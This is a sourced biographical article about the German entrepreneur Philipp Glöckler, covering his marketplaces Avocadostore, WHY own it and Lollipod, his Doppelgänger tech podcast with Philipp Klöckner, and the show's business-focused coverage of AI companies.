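# Philipp Glöckler: Founder and Co-Host of the Doppelgänger Podcast

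## Education and companies: Avocadostore, WHY own it and Lollipod

Philipp Glöckler, also spelled Gloeckler, is a German internet entrepreneur who co-founded the online marketplace Avocadostore, the lending app WHY own it and the podcast-advertising service Lollipod. He also hosts the technology and business podcast Doppelgänger with Philipp Klöckner, an investor and adviser. According to OMKB's *Philipp Klöckner*, Klöckner worked on search-engine optimisation and then as marketing chief at the price-comparison site Idealo, moved on to the flat-rental site Wimdu and the start-up builder Rocket Internet, and now advises investment funds and growing companies.

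Little is on record about Glöckler's education or salaried work. *Philipp Gloeckler*, a speaker profile for a live recording of the podcast in November 2022, describes him as an "entrepreneur, consultant and executive" but names no employer or client. His profile on Product Hunt, a site where people share new software, is also titled *Philipp Gloeckler* and lists a single job title, founder of WHY own it GmbH (a German limited company). Neither profile mentions a school or degree.

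All three of his companies were marketplaces. A marketplace connects buyers with sellers, or lenders with borrowers, without owning the goods. Unlike an ordinary shop, it doesn't bear the loss on unsold stock, and it usually earns a commission, a percentage of each sale. Grötsch (2015) pointed out in *The shareconomy has proven itself* that Airbnb owns no holiday flats and Uber no cars, and he thought this made such companies very light and agile. A marketplace is hard to start because buyers and sellers each have no reason to join before the other group does.

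### Avocadostore

The idea for Avocadostore came from small clothing labels that were going out of business, according to Mimi Sewalski, the company's managing director, in Userlike's *The Story of Avocadostore*. Glöckler and Stephan Uhrenbacher noticed countless labels that printed their own shirts and sold them from tiny shops, first in Berlin, where Glöckler was at the time, and later in Hamburg. Many of these had to close because they earned too little. The two men planned a shared online shop where such labels would reach more customers at low risk and shoppers would find a sustainable alternative to almost any conventional product. This is a later manager's account in a friendly company portrait published by Userlike, which sells customer-chat software, and the article quotes neither founder.

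Sources disagree on when Avocadostore was founded and who founded it. According to the speaker profile, Glöckler co-founded it in 2009. The Platform Group (2024), which bought most of the company that year, says it was founded in Hamburg in 2010, and Avocadostore (2024) gives the same year in its guidance for partners who write about the brand. Glöckler may be counting from the idea and the company from its launch, but no source confirms this. Userlike credits Glöckler and Uhrenbacher together, while Seedtable's *Avocadostore.de*, an entry in a start-up database, lists only Uhrenbacher. Sewalski's version deserves more weight because she worked at the company from early on and the database entry gives no source.

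Avocadostore explains its name by saying that in 2010 the avocado was the symbol of the American environmental movement, and hardly anyone knew it was not very climate-friendly. The company has kept the name because, it argues, judgements about sustainability change as people learn more.

Userlike reports that Avocadostore's revenue rose from €100,000 in 2011 to more than €5 million in 2015, or about 2.7-fold each year on average. Userlike does not specify whether "revenue" means the value of everything sellers sold through the marketplace or only the share that the company kept. At a commission of 15%, for example, goods worth €5 million would leave the company €750,000. Neither Userlike's article nor the company's own descriptions of itself give Avocadostore's actual fee.

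Glöckler was probably not responsible for the later part of this growth, although the date he left daily management is missing. According to Userlike, both founders had already left the operating business when Sewalski and her team changed how the shop presented its products. Sewalski joined in 2011 according to Userlike, or at the start in 2010 according to Kuyichi, a clothing brand that profiled her on its blog. Glöckler had his next company, WHY own it, running by the autumn of 2014, which suggests that he had handed over Avocadostore before then, though he could have run both for a while. When Userlike published its portrait, Sewalski was leading the company with Daniel Olesen-Fett, who had arrived in 2015. Glöckler and Uhrenbacher deserve credit for the idea and for getting the marketplace going, and Sewalski and her colleagues for running it during at least part of the growth to €5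 million.

Sewalski's team, rather than the founders, changed how Avocadostore described its products. Sewalski had found that the word "organic" put people off, including her own family. So she showed friends and relatives jeans and crank-powered torches without mentioning that they were sustainable, and talked about where each item came from and how it was made. Their interest grew quickly. Avocadostore then began to put long background texts on its product pages, and added a system of ten criteria, such as organic farming, working conditions, durability and carbon footprint, to make the texts easier to take in. It now also requires every product to meet at least two of the criteria, and the seller has to explain how.

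When Userlike published its portrait, Avocadostore had 460 sellers and around 85,000 items. By March 2024 it had more than 1,500 retailers and over 500,000 products from about 6,000 brands. It still advertised itself as a stage for small labels and local shops, as its founders had originally intended.

In January 2024 The Platform Group, a Düsseldorf company that runs online marketplaces in 18 sectors, agreed to buy a majority stake in Avocadostore, paying partly in cash and partly in its own shares. The previous sole owner was GLG Green Lifestyle, a Berlin holding company that also held most of the consumer magazine ÖKO-TEST and the sustainability site Utopia.de. Glöckler and Uhrenbacher therefore no longer had any direct shares by then, but the announcement doesn't include when they sold or at what price. Avocadostore has kept operating for years after the founders' involvement ended, and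 The Platform Group's *Sustainability industry* lists it among the group's marketplaces.

### WHY own it

With WHY own it, Glöckler moved from selling things to lending them. The app let people use their phones to borrow things their friends seldom used, such as a drill or a board game, instead of buying their own. A few days after it appeared in the App Store, the news site deutsche-startups.de interviewed Glöckler under the headline *Mobile gibt es nichts Vergleichbares* ("there is nothing comparable on mobile"), which was his own claim about the product. The interview's introduction indicates that he did not build the company alone.

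*Empirical analysis of customer motives in the shareconomy* (Balck and Cracau, 2015), a survey of why Germans use sharing services, gives the clearest description of WHY own it's terms ("shareconomy" is a German coinage for the sharing economy). Private individuals lent to each other for short periods. Borrowing was always free, and the company charged no general fee for using the app. Its closest competitor in the survey, the website Leihdirwas, let lenders set a rental price, took a commission and provided insurance. WHY own it could not take a commission on free loans, so any income would have had to come from elsewhere, such as advertising or partner companies. Neither the interview's introduction nor the survey describes a plan for this.

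Balck and Cracau carried out their main survey online in October 2014, about half a year before the app closed. They asked 105 people about eight services, two each in accommodation, car sharing, household goods and clothing. For each service, participants divided ten points among five possible motives, in whole numbers. The averages for the two lending services were as follows:

| Motive | WHY own it | Leihdirwas | All eight services |
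| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saving money | 3.12 | 2.97 | 3.45 |
| Use without ownership | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| Access to special products | 1.81 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| Protecting the environment | 1.59 | 1.36 | 1.70 |
| Fast and easy access | 1.53 | 1.65 | 1.54 |

Saving money was the top motive, as it was for seven of the eight services. The exception was Prêt-à-Louer, a designer fashion rental service, where access to special products scored slightly higher. Avoiding ownership, the motive in the app's name, came second, and it scored higher for household goods than for accommodation, cars or clothing. The difference between the two lending services' scores for special products was statistically significant, and Balck and Cracau suggested that people expect more exclusive products from a service that charges.

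The scores rank motives for borrowing and do not measure demand for the app, because every participant had ten points to distribute, even those who would never borrow anything. Participants also did not have to be users of the services they rated. The questions covered reasons for borrowing but not for lending, although Balck and Cracau noted that a lending service has to attract lenders too, and thought that the name WHY own it did this well.

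Their preparatory round produced a more worrying result for an app about friends. In September 2014 they had 15 people rate ten motives from 1 to 5, to pick the five for the main survey. For household goods, meeting and talking to other people came last, at 2.43, while saving money scored 4.33. Fifteen people is a tiny sample, but the result fits the full paper's conclusion that marketing built on social or ethical appeals might not work.

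The app closed soon after that. On 21 April 2015, Grötsch mentioned the closure on the e-commerce blog Handelskraft as if readers already knew about it. He brought it up because commentators had just concluded that truly social sharing models were bound to fail, and the closure seemed to prove them right. Grötsch agreed only in part. He thought sharing as a business was growing and becoming more professional, and regretted that start-ups that wanted to improve the world had such a hard time in it. He gave no specific cause for the closure and did not quote Glöckler, whose own explanation has not surfaced.

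Research on similar companies suggests some possible reasons. In *Reasons for Failures of Sharing Economy Businesses*, Chasin, von Hoffen and colleagues (2018) tracked 521 sharing platforms over 35 months, during which 122 (23%) stopped operating. They also studied 17 businesses in depth, interviewed their managers, and identified seven common reasons for failure. Usually several applied to the same company. The right-hand column below shows how many of the 17 businesses they list under each reason.

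| Reason for failure | What it means | Businesses (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden resource needs | Running the platform takes more time, staff and money than the founders expected | 10 |
| Unclear law | Few explicit rules exist for private people who offer paid services | 9 |
| Too few providers | Demand is there, but not enough people offer anything | 7 |
| Poor market analysis | Founders misjudge demand or competition, or users can deal with each other outside the platform | 7 |
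| Trust and safety | The platform has little control over quality, which scares people off | 3 |
| Technology that does not scale | The system cannot cope with fast growth | 3 |
| Acquisition | A buyer moves the users to its own platform and ends the brand | 0 |

WHY own it was not one of the 17. The three German businesses among them were for car sharing, charging stations and lodging, and the only one for goods of all kinds was Canadian. Chasin and colleagues do not give WHY own it as an example in their presentation of the results either, but it may well be among the 521 platforms, which they do not list in full there.

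So we can only guess from the app's design which of the study's reasons apply to it, but some fit better than others. The legal problem mostly concerns paid services, and this one was free. Lending to friends should make trust easier. A shortage of providers looks much more likely. Suppose ten of a user's friends install the app and each lists five things. As long as lending stays among friends, that user has fifty objects to choose from, even if the app has a hundred thousand users elsewhere. A user who needs a drill and doesn't find one among those fifty will buy one. Users could also easily bypass the app, since people who know each other can ask directly.

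Because lending on WHY own it was free, the app could earn only indirect income, meaning money that does not come from the transactions themselves. Chasin and colleagues found that the failed platforms tended to rely on such income, and they advise founders against it. They also found some of the highest failure rates among platforms that accepted any sort of object, as WHY own it roughly did.

Their results also cast some doubt on Grötsch's optimism. He cited as one sign of a healthy industry that the French ride-sharing company BlaBlaCar had taken over two German competitors. Chasin and colleagues count such takeovers as a way for sharing businesses to fail, and BlaBlaCar is one of their two examples of a buyer.

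### Lollipod

Lollipod, Glöckler's third marketplace, was designed from the start for paying customers. He founded it in 2022 with Phillip Grote, according to *Philipp Gloeckler*, and announced it on his own podcast. *Philipp Glöckler startet Marktplatz für Podcast-Werbung*, a report on the launch in the trade magazine W&V, names Glöckler as the founder and leaves out Grote.

Lollipod was a marketplace where podcasters could sell advertising slots to companies. Advertisers otherwise have to negotiate with each show or its agent, which is a lot of work for a single advertisement. Glöckler wanted to automate the process and reduce it to a few clicks. Several well-known shows were open for booking on the first day, including *Baby got Business* and the podcast of the technology magazine t3n.

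Advertisers chose a show and then the episodes in which their advertisement would run. A company launching a product in the second week of June could therefore buy only that week's episodes.

W&V reported that Lollipod kept 5% of the net price of each booking; net price normally means the price before value-added tax. On a booking of €2,000 net, Lollipod would earn €100. W&V does not specify who bears the fee, but if it is deducted from the podcaster's share, the podcaster keeps €1,900. To take in €100,000 a year, Lollipod would have to arrange a thousand bookings of that size, or €2 million of advertising.

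It is unknown whether Lollipod ever got near such numbers. The last dated record of the company is from November 2022, when Glöckler was still appearing at events as its co-founder. No report of a sale, a closure or later turnover has surfaced, and it is unclear whether the company still takes bookings.

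## Hosting Doppelgänger and TokenMade

When Glöckler announced Lollipod on Doppelgänger in 2022, he and Klöckner had been recording the podcast for about two years. They talk in German about technology companies, shares and start-ups, usually for more than an hour. The title is probably a joke about their names, which are almost identical.

It is unclear how Glöckler and Klöckner met or which of them suggested a podcast. Klöckner came closest to giving a motive in an OMKB interview from around spring 2022, judging by its references to the war in Ukraine. He said that guests and episodes under 45 minutes do most to make a podcast grow, but that Doppelgänger had never had either. He said they had wanted to make their own kind of show, whatever the usual advice, and to spread knowledge. Klöckner was speaking for both of them, and Glöckler's account might differ.

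### Launch and format

The podcast almost certainly began in the early summer of 2020. The earliest episode with a known date, Doppelgänger Tech Talk's *#007 Amazon & Malls* (2020), came out on 16 August 2020 and runs for 111 minutes. Episode 50 of Doppelgänger Tech Talk (2021) followed on 12 June 2021, so the hosts published 43 episodes in 43 weeks. At that rate, the first episode would have appeared around 5 July 2020, though a less regular start could shift the date by a week or two. The topics listed after its title, "Ground Rules", include Wirecard, which fits the estimate because the German payments company had filed for insolvency in late June.

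The hosts moved to two episodes a week around the middle of 2021. An early OMKB interview with Klöckner still called the podcast weekly, but by 25 August 2023 they had reached episode 278, almost exactly two a week since episode 50. They have kept up that pace, releasing another 280 episodes in the 140 weeks to 2 May 2026, when episode 558 came out. In August 2025, new episodes appeared on Tuesdays and Fridays, according to the dates in PodcastAI's *Doppelgänger Tech Talk*.

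Much of the airtime on *Doppelgänger* goes to listed companies' quarterly results. In episode 558, which covered a busy week, results filled about 43 of the 92 minutes, according to the time stamps Glöckler and Klöckner published with it. Google's results took 13 minutes and Meta's 11, while Apple's and Microsoft's took about three each. The hosts also covered results from Amazon, Reddit, Robinhood and Spotify. The rest of the episode was company news, such as SpaceX's plans to go public.

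The hosts also answer listeners' questions, sometimes at length. Episode 557 opened with seven minutes on one question. In September 2023, the hosts spent 24 minutes on a listener who wanted to become a freelance consultant on customer-management software and asked how to signal competence, win clients and set fees.

The hosts offer a newsletter with the week's news every Monday and a public spreadsheet, which they link in the show notes. They also link a disclaimer and ask listeners to read it before buying shares without doing their own analysis. In June 2021, they used the notes to thank the podcast's community for a spreadsheet of 136 apps that Apple had shown at its developer conference.

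Advertising pays for at least part of the Doppelgänger podcast. Klöckner told OMKB in 2022 that he and Glöckler tried not to make too much money from their audience, so they ran few advertisements and sold no merchandise. Later show notes carry advertisements for the computer maker Lenovo and the wealth manager LIQID, and the 2026 notes direct listeners to a page of partners' offers. A 2023 advertisement promoted a summit of the web-hosting company IONOS at which Klöckner was to give a keynote. The advertising revenue is unknown.

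### Audience

Klöckner told OMKB that the podcast had started 2022 with about 25,000 listeners per episode, that its best episode so far had drawn just under 40,000, and that the hosts wanted to double the starting figure within the year. Glöckler and Klöckner now put the audience at more than 50,000 people, twice a week, which is roughly that target.

The newer figure is harder to interpret because it comes from the podcast's promotional description, which gives no method for counting listeners. The description already contained the same sentence in July 2025, so the figure can't show whether the audience grew or shrank over the following year.

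Chart positions are an outside check on the show's popularity, though they don't measure audience size. On 28 July 2025, when the show had 479 episodes, it ranked second among marketing podcasts and ninth among business podcasts on Apple's German charts, according to My Podcast Data's *Doppelgänger Tech Talk*. Among all podcasts in Germany, it ranked 99th on Apple and 195th on Spotify.

About 90% of the listeners in 2022 were men and 8% were women, which Klöckner called disappointing. He attributed the imbalance partly to the subject and partly to having two male hosts. He wanted to improve the balance but ruled out inviting guests for that purpose, because the show had to stay authentic.

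The hosts also tried several ways for listeners to talk to them before settling on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. They began with Clubhouse, an app for live audio conversations whose brief boom in Germany OMKB credits partly to Klöckner. For a time they also used the messaging service Telegram, but had geopolitical reservations about staying. They then tried Signal, a more secure messenger, and immediately hit its limit of 1,000 people per group. They chose Discord over the similar Slack because they did not want the community to feel like work. By the time of the interview, their Discord server had 5,000 members, of whom about 300 were online at almost any moment. Klöckner said that he and Glöckler were active there every day and that people who wrote to them usually got an answer within 24 hours.

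A fundraiser in 2022 showed how attached some of these listeners were. The hosts asked for donations to Mission Lifeline, a charity that normally rescues refugees in the Mediterranean and was then bringing people from Ukraine to safety. They offered a limited-edition hoodie to anyone who gave more than €500, and the campaign raised over €650,000. Even if every donor had given just enough to qualify, that would be only about 1,300 people, a small fraction of the audience. Klöckner thought that many had given out of conviction but that the artificial scarcity had helped. He took the result as a sign that the podcast had become a stronger brand than his own name.

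### What each host brings

Klöckner's career is much better documented than Glöckler's. According to the speaker profile *Philipp 'Pip' Klöckner*, he worked at Idealo from 2005 to 2011, part of that time as a product manager. He then worked at Rocket Internet on marketing, product and data analysis for marketplaces and classified-advertising sites in many countries. The profile credits him with contributing to more than 100 young companies, about a dozen of which reached a valuation of over a billion dollars. Since 2017 he has mainly worked as an adviser, and he also invests his own money in start-ups. According to OMKB, he also sits on the supervisory board of HomeToGo, a search site for holiday rentals.

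This gives him inside knowledge of many companies like those discussed on the show, and sometimes a financial interest in them. OMR Podcast's *Digital-Experte Philipp "Pip" Klöckner über Gorillas, Frank Thelen und Atomkraft* covers, among other topics, his confidence in his own investment in Gorillas, a grocery-delivery start-up. Doppelgänger had covered Gorillas as early as episode 7, though he may not yet have been an investor.

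The podcast's one-sentence description of Glöckler names none of his companies and says he "was" an entrepreneur, consultant and executive. His 2022 speaker profile lists the same three roles, but not in the past tense. The change could mean that he was no longer running a company by July 2025, when the description was already in use, but it could also be loose wording.

The biographies suggest a founder talking to an investor. The show notes give some idea of what happens in practice. My Podcast Data reproduces the notes for ten episodes from 2023 and 2024. Leaving aside advertisements and lists of links, the summaries single out Klöckner in five episodes and Glöckler in only one.

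Klöckner mostly goes through documents and numbers on the podcast. On 1 September 2023 he went through an investor presentation for the planned stock-market listing of FC Barcelona's media business, which took up more than 48 of the episode's 86 minutes. Four days later he explained why he had been wrong about Arlo Technologies, a listed company. The following week he explained his doubts about crowdfunding, using the chocolate brand Nucao as an example, and suggested how a 40-year-old millionaire might invest.

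Glöckler's one appearance is in episode 374, of 26 July 2024. The episode opened with 15 minutes on a live podcast by the musicians Bill and Tom Kaulitz, which he had attended in Hamburg. The hosts later discussed internet search. Glöckler had telephoned the chief business officer of Perplexity, an AI search company, shortly before OpenAI announced a competing product. The notes then include the question of whether Klöckner believes Perplexity has a real chance against Google.

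One episode out of more than 500 can't support general claims about the show. The five-to-one count is also weak evidence that Glöckler says less, because the person who delivers an analysis naturally appears in a summary, while a host who asks good questions or raises objections could talk for half the episode without appearing in it. The notes also don't show how often he disagrees with Klöckner.

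Glöckler's experience as a founder would be useful for several of the topics. Episode 7 covered how marketplaces work, about a decade after he helped start Avocadostore. Another episode covered how to pay managing directors and co-founders who join a company late. But the notes do not attribute either discussion to him, and Klöckner had also built marketplaces.

The links for an August 2024 episode include a LinkedIn post in which Glöckler was looking for experts on three sets of European corporate sustainability rules, which cover what companies must report and how they must check their supply chains. The subject is close to that of Avocadostore, but the link doesn't show what he wanted the experts for.

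Klöckner told OMKB that Glöckler uses a lot of gender-inclusive German. Many German nouns for people have separate male and female forms, and speakers who want to include everyone often say a combined form such as "Hörer:innen" (listeners), with a short pause where the colon stands. Klöckner prefers wording that avoids the issue because he finds it more pleasant to listen to. They had not agreed on a rule, and each did it his own way.

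### Live shows

At the end of 2021, the hosts held a Christmas party for listeners on the streaming site Twitch. Klöckner described it as a one-off experiment. Listeners were asking for more videos and events, but he was wary of doing things just because they were possible. He preferred to ask which new idea he and Glöckler would choose if they could carry out only one a year.

The first live recording with a known date was scheduled for 22 November 2022 at 17:30 as part of a conference programme. The programme listed it under "Decision Making" and included speaker profiles for both hosts.

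The podcast later appeared on a larger stage at OMR, a marketing festival in Hamburg. The programme for 6 May 2026 lists "Doppelgänger Podcast Unplugged" from 17:05 to 17:40, near the end of the second and last day, with Glöckler and Klöckner giving their personal review of the festival. OMR billed this as a premiere, which must refer to the festival review, because the 2022 session was also a live podcast. The 35-minute slot was shorter than any regular episode the hosts had released by the spring of 2022.

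Klöckner also had his own 50-minute talk that day, a "crash course" on the state of AI. OMR had invited him as both an analyst and a podcast host, while Glöckler's speaker page lists only the joint session.

### TokenMade

In 2026 Glöckler began co-hosting a second podcast, TokenMade, with Christian Byza. In June, Apple Podcasts listed it among the new shows on *Firmengründung*, its German page for podcasts about founding companies. Apple described the show as twice weekly. The date of the first episode is unknown, but TokenMade probably started that spring, since two other new shows on the page had dates in May.

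Early on, the same page ranked it second in its category, behind a podcast by the entrepreneurs Christian Wolf and Eric Demuth and ahead of two long-established American shows, *The Prof G Pod* and *The Tim Ferriss Show*. The ranking covered one narrow category on one day, and Apple does not publish listener numbers with it.

TokenMade's subject is less certain than its category suggests. The "token" in its name could be a unit of text that an AI language model processes or a digital asset on a blockchain, and either would fit a podcast about founding companies. It is also unclear whether the show continued after June 2026. If it did, and Doppelgänger kept to its usual schedule, Glöckler would have been hosting four episodes a week.

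## OpenAI and the AI business on Doppelgänger

Glöckler and Klöckner cover artificial intelligence on Doppelgänger mainly as a business. They talk about what AI companies earn and spend, who is funding or buying them, and whose product is ahead. They discuss safety and regulation when those topics are in the week's news.

Time stamps from four episodes in 2026 support this description. Three are consecutive and came out between 25 April and 2 May, according to Glöckler and Klöckner's show notes. The fourth, *OpenAIs Rohmargen-Problem* ("OpenAI's gross-margin problem"), is from February. The table compares the airtime for AI companies, products and markets with the airtime for AI's dangers and military uses. It includes the whole segment when dangers or military uses were combined with another subject, but leaves out segments that combined AI business with something else, so if anything it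 overstates the share for dangers and military uses.

| Episode | Length (minutes) | AI business and products | AI dangers and military uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 539 (February 2026) | over 104 | 54 | 10 |
| 556 (25 April 2026) | 105 | 43 | 0 |
| 557 (29 April 2026) | 70 | 34 | 8 |
| 558 (2 May 2026) | 92 | 16 | 10 |

The hosts spent about 147 minutes on business, roughly five times the 28 minutes they spent on dangers and military uses. The business figure for episode 558 is low because the hosts spent nearly half of that episode on quarterly results, which the table leaves out. AI mattered in those results too, because rising AI costs were part of the reason Meta's shares fell despite strong growth.

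The evidence for 2025 is thinner because PodcastAI lists only the titles of episodes 481 to 485, from August. Four of the five mention an AI company, product or trend. Episode 482, from 8 August, combined the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 and a $500 billion valuation with results from Airbnb, Uber, Duolingo and Shopify. Episode 485's title paired "flirty chatbots with conspiracy theories" with a "bubble indicator".

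In September 2023 the hosts spent about two minutes on OpenAI's revenue, according to the time stamps that My Podcast Data reproduces. In July 2024 they spent up to 18 minutes on OpenAI's losses.

### OpenAI's forecasts and missed targets

In the February 2026 episode, the hosts spent 14 minutes on OpenAI's latest forecast. The company had again raised its expected revenue, to $284 billion by 2030, including $150 billion from consumers. The hosts also linked to a CNBC report that OpenAI had told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030.

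The "gross margin" in the episode's title is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product. Most software companies have low direct costs because serving one more customer adds almost nothing. An AI company, however, pays for computing power every time someone uses its model. If it spends 60 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue, its gross margin is 40%, and the remaining 40 cents have to cover research, salaries and everything else. The show notes do not include OpenAI's actual margin.

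Two months later, in episode 557, the hosts spent seven and a half minutes on the news that OpenAI had missed its internal targets for revenue and users, and linked to a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Hard Fork, a *New York Times* technology podcast, included the same news in its reading list, under the headline "OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO". An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The Doppelgänger notes leave out how far OpenAI fell short and over what period, so it is hard to tell whether the 2030 forecast was in trouble too.

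OpenAI had been worried about Anthropic for some time. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff that they were in a "code red" and called Anthropic's success with business customers a wake-up call. The source is The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI's Dead*, a commentary whose title shows a bias against OpenAI, though its quotations are specific.

OpenAI has since fallen behind Anthropic in valuation and in its plans to go public. A funding round reported in early June valued Anthropic at $965 billion, against $852 billion for OpenAI in March, according to IT Reseller's *Anthropic vor möglichem Börsengang erstmals mehr Wert als OpenAI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing from autumn 2026 to 2027, while Anthropic was aiming for October. The missed targets may have contributed to the delay, but Quartz does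 not give them as the reason. Both companies want to spend the money from their listings on the race to build superintelligent AI, according to DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026), so the delay could affect more people than OpenAI's shareholders.

Episode 557 also included four minutes on Microsoft, OpenAI's most important early backer. According to the notes, the two companies are dissolving their "exclusive partnership". They remained partners but ended the exclusivity, as the headlines show. The one on Hard Fork's list is "Microsoft and OpenAI Loosen Their Partnership", and the *Wall Street Journal* headline that the hosts linked to is about new freedoms for both sides. The notes also include the phrase that OpenAI "keeps the revenue share". The meaning was presumably clear in the episode, but the phrase alone could mean that OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft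 part of its revenue or that it can now keep the money for itself.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

The investment discussed longest in episode 557 was Google's in Anthropic. Google had agreed to invest up to $40 billion, with the first $10 billion at an old valuation of $350 billion. By then, Anthropic's shares were trading privately at prices that implied a value of more than $1 trillion.

The German notes give that second figure as "$1 Billion", which is easy to mistranslate because a German *Billion* is an English trillion. The same word appears in the notes to episode 556, for the potential market SpaceX estimated in its share prospectus. The notes give it as "$28,5 Billion", or $28.5 trillion, of which SpaceX attributed $26.5 trillion to AI.

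A new investor's stake is the money invested divided by the company's value after the money has arrived. Assuming that the $350 billion excludes Google's investment, the two prices give:

- at $350 billion, 10 ÷ (350 + 10), or about 2.8% of Anthropic;
- at $1 trillion, 10 ÷ (1,000 + 10), or about 1%.

Google would have had to pay about $28.6 billion to get 2.8% at the higher price. The episode's title jokes that a notary would ask about a pistol in the room. Notaries certify many company deals in Germany, and the joke is that nobody would sell so cheaply without being threatened.

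The joke depends on whether the trillion-dollar price was real. Private trades in a company's existing shares are often small, so a few eager buyers can push the price well above what a large investor would pay. In this case the price held up fairly well. About five weeks later, IT Reseller reported a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion including the new money, and so at $900 billion without it. That $900 billion is a little below the private price and more than two and a half times what Google paid.

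Anthropic may still have had good reasons to accept. The two companies may have agreed on the price months earlier, when $350 billion was a normal valuation. Google makes its own AI chips, which the hosts had discussed four days before, and could offer scarce computing power as well as money. The notes don't include terms for the remaining $30 billion, so the 2.8% applies only to the first part of the deal.

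Google's bargain may have improved since. In August, Fortune's *Anthropic targets $2 trillion IPO in October* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic expected to go public at a valuation of around $2 trillion, though the company had not formally set it. Anthropic issued new shares to other investors in the June round, which reduced Google's stake from 2.8% to about 2.6%. At $2 trillion, that stake would be worth around $52 billion, five times what Google paid.

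According to the same report, investors expected Anthropic's revenue run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) to reach between $100 billion and $120 billion by the end of 2026. At a $2 trillion valuation, the company would be going public at about 17 to 20 times its yearly revenue. That is expensive, but much less absurd than the same valuation would be for a company with a few billion dollars in sales.

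### Deals, Stargate and the Musk trial

The hosts gave products more attention in episode 556. They opened with seven minutes on ChatGPT Images 2, a tool that could make infographics, menus and comic strips from a written request. They also covered GPT-5.5, which had just overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on many benchmarks. In the same segment, they discussed how SpaceX wanted to buy the AI coding tool Cursor for $60 billion. According to the *Financial Times* headline that the hosts linked to, SpaceX had secured a right to buy Cursor. The notes suggest that SpaceX was probably trying to make its AI revenue look better before going public.

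Episode 558 has a more dramatic title, in which Stargate, OpenAI's project to build huge data centres with SoftBank and others, "collapses". According to the notes, which link to a *Financial Times* report, data centres in Britain, Norway and Texas had been dropped from the plans. Losing three sites is a serious setback, but it doesn't show that the rest of the project had failed. The hosts spent about two and a half minutes on the story, less than a third of the time they spent on the results of Reddit, Robinhood and Spotify. Titles are therefore a poor guide to airtime, which is also a reason not to read too much into those from August 2025.

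In episode 557, the hosts spent nearly seven minutes on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which had just gone to trial, and on a *New York Times* report about Musk's use of SpaceX as a personal source of money. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was seeking up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

By episode 558 the trial no longer had its own segment. About the trial, the notes mention only Musk's admission that his AI company, xAI, distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which lets a company copy some of a competitor's abilities without repeating all of its work. The hosts linked to a *Wired* report of the admission.

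Distillation is one of the few technical subjects the hosts discussed repeatedly. In February, they spent 12 minutes on Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies had used up to 24,000 fake accounts to extract answers from Claude. In episode 558, they spent another nine and a half minutes on distillation after a report that Tencent had trained a new model with Anthropic's help. These discussions seem to have been mostly about competition. If competitors can cheaply copy a model, its developer has less time to earn back what it spent on training, and the valuations discussed in the rest of the episode become harder to justify.

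### Jobs and safety

The longest AI segment in the four episodes, at 22 minutes, was about "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a Citrini Research article that described a disastrous future for companies that sell software by subscription. The article spread widely, and shares in ServiceNow, DoorDash and Cloudflare fell. The hosts may have given it so much time because its prediction had already cost shareholders money.

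They have also discussed what AI means for workers. In September 2023 they spent 15 minutes on knowledge work and whether AI could help with Germany's shortage of skilled workers. In April 2026 they spent almost eight minutes on job cuts, including Meta's plan to lay off 10% of its staff to focus on AI and Microsoft's offer of severance pay to 7% of its US workforce. The notes record no conclusion from either discussion.

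In February, the hosts spent nearly five minutes discussing OpenAI's handling of warning signs before a mass shooting in Canada. Staff had noticed the signs in the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT months earlier but did not report them to the authorities. The case raises a difficult question about when an AI company should pass on private conversations, but the notes contain only the news, not the hosts' views.

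The same notes mention that the American senator Bernie Sanders had called for a moratorium after talking to the heads of AI companies, though this had no segment of its own. They also describe the Pentagon as working with Google, OpenAI and xAI "without guardrails". That item links to an Axios report whose headline covers only xAI, so the claim about Google and OpenAI needs another source. In episode 557, the hosts spent four minutes on a secret agreement that Google had signed with the Pentagon despite protests from employees.

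The hosts came closest to discussing the risks of powerful models when they covered Mythos, an Anthropic model. In episode 557 they discussed companies' panic about it. Three days later, in the last ten minutes of episode 558, they discussed the investor David Sacks's attempt to demystify it. It is unclear from the notes whether they agreed with him.

### Glöckler's own views

Doppelgänger's show notes are good evidence that the hosts discussed a topic, and the time stamps show roughly for how long. But the notes are poor evidence of what either host thinks, because they contain plenty of opinions, such as the notary joke and the suspicion about SpaceX's motives, but almost never with a name attached. The hosts may not even write the notes themselves, since the 2023 notes credit someone else with post-production.

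Some of these opinions sound like Klöckner's. In *TechBro Propaganda Network*, an issue of his pipnet newsletter, he argued that 80% of SpaceX's targeted valuation had been "fabricated in the last 12 months". He is also the host with a public role as an AI expert. DIGITAL X's speaker page, *Doppelgänger Podcast*, lists AI as his focus, and in 2023 the show notes linked to a "Podcast AI by Pip", which uses his nickname. But Glöckler could have made the same point about SpaceX first, or argued against it on air.

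The notes mention Glöckler by name in only one AI discussion, in July 2024, after he had phoned Perplexity's chief business officer. The hosts spent 14 minutes on Perplexity and almost six on OpenAI's competing search product. The notes don't include what he learned from the call or what he thought of Perplexity's chances.

No known transcript, post or interview gives Glöckler's own view of OpenAI, AI regulation, AI safety or AI's effect on jobs. The podcast recordings are free, so anyone who can tell the two hosts' voices apart could check who made a particular argument.
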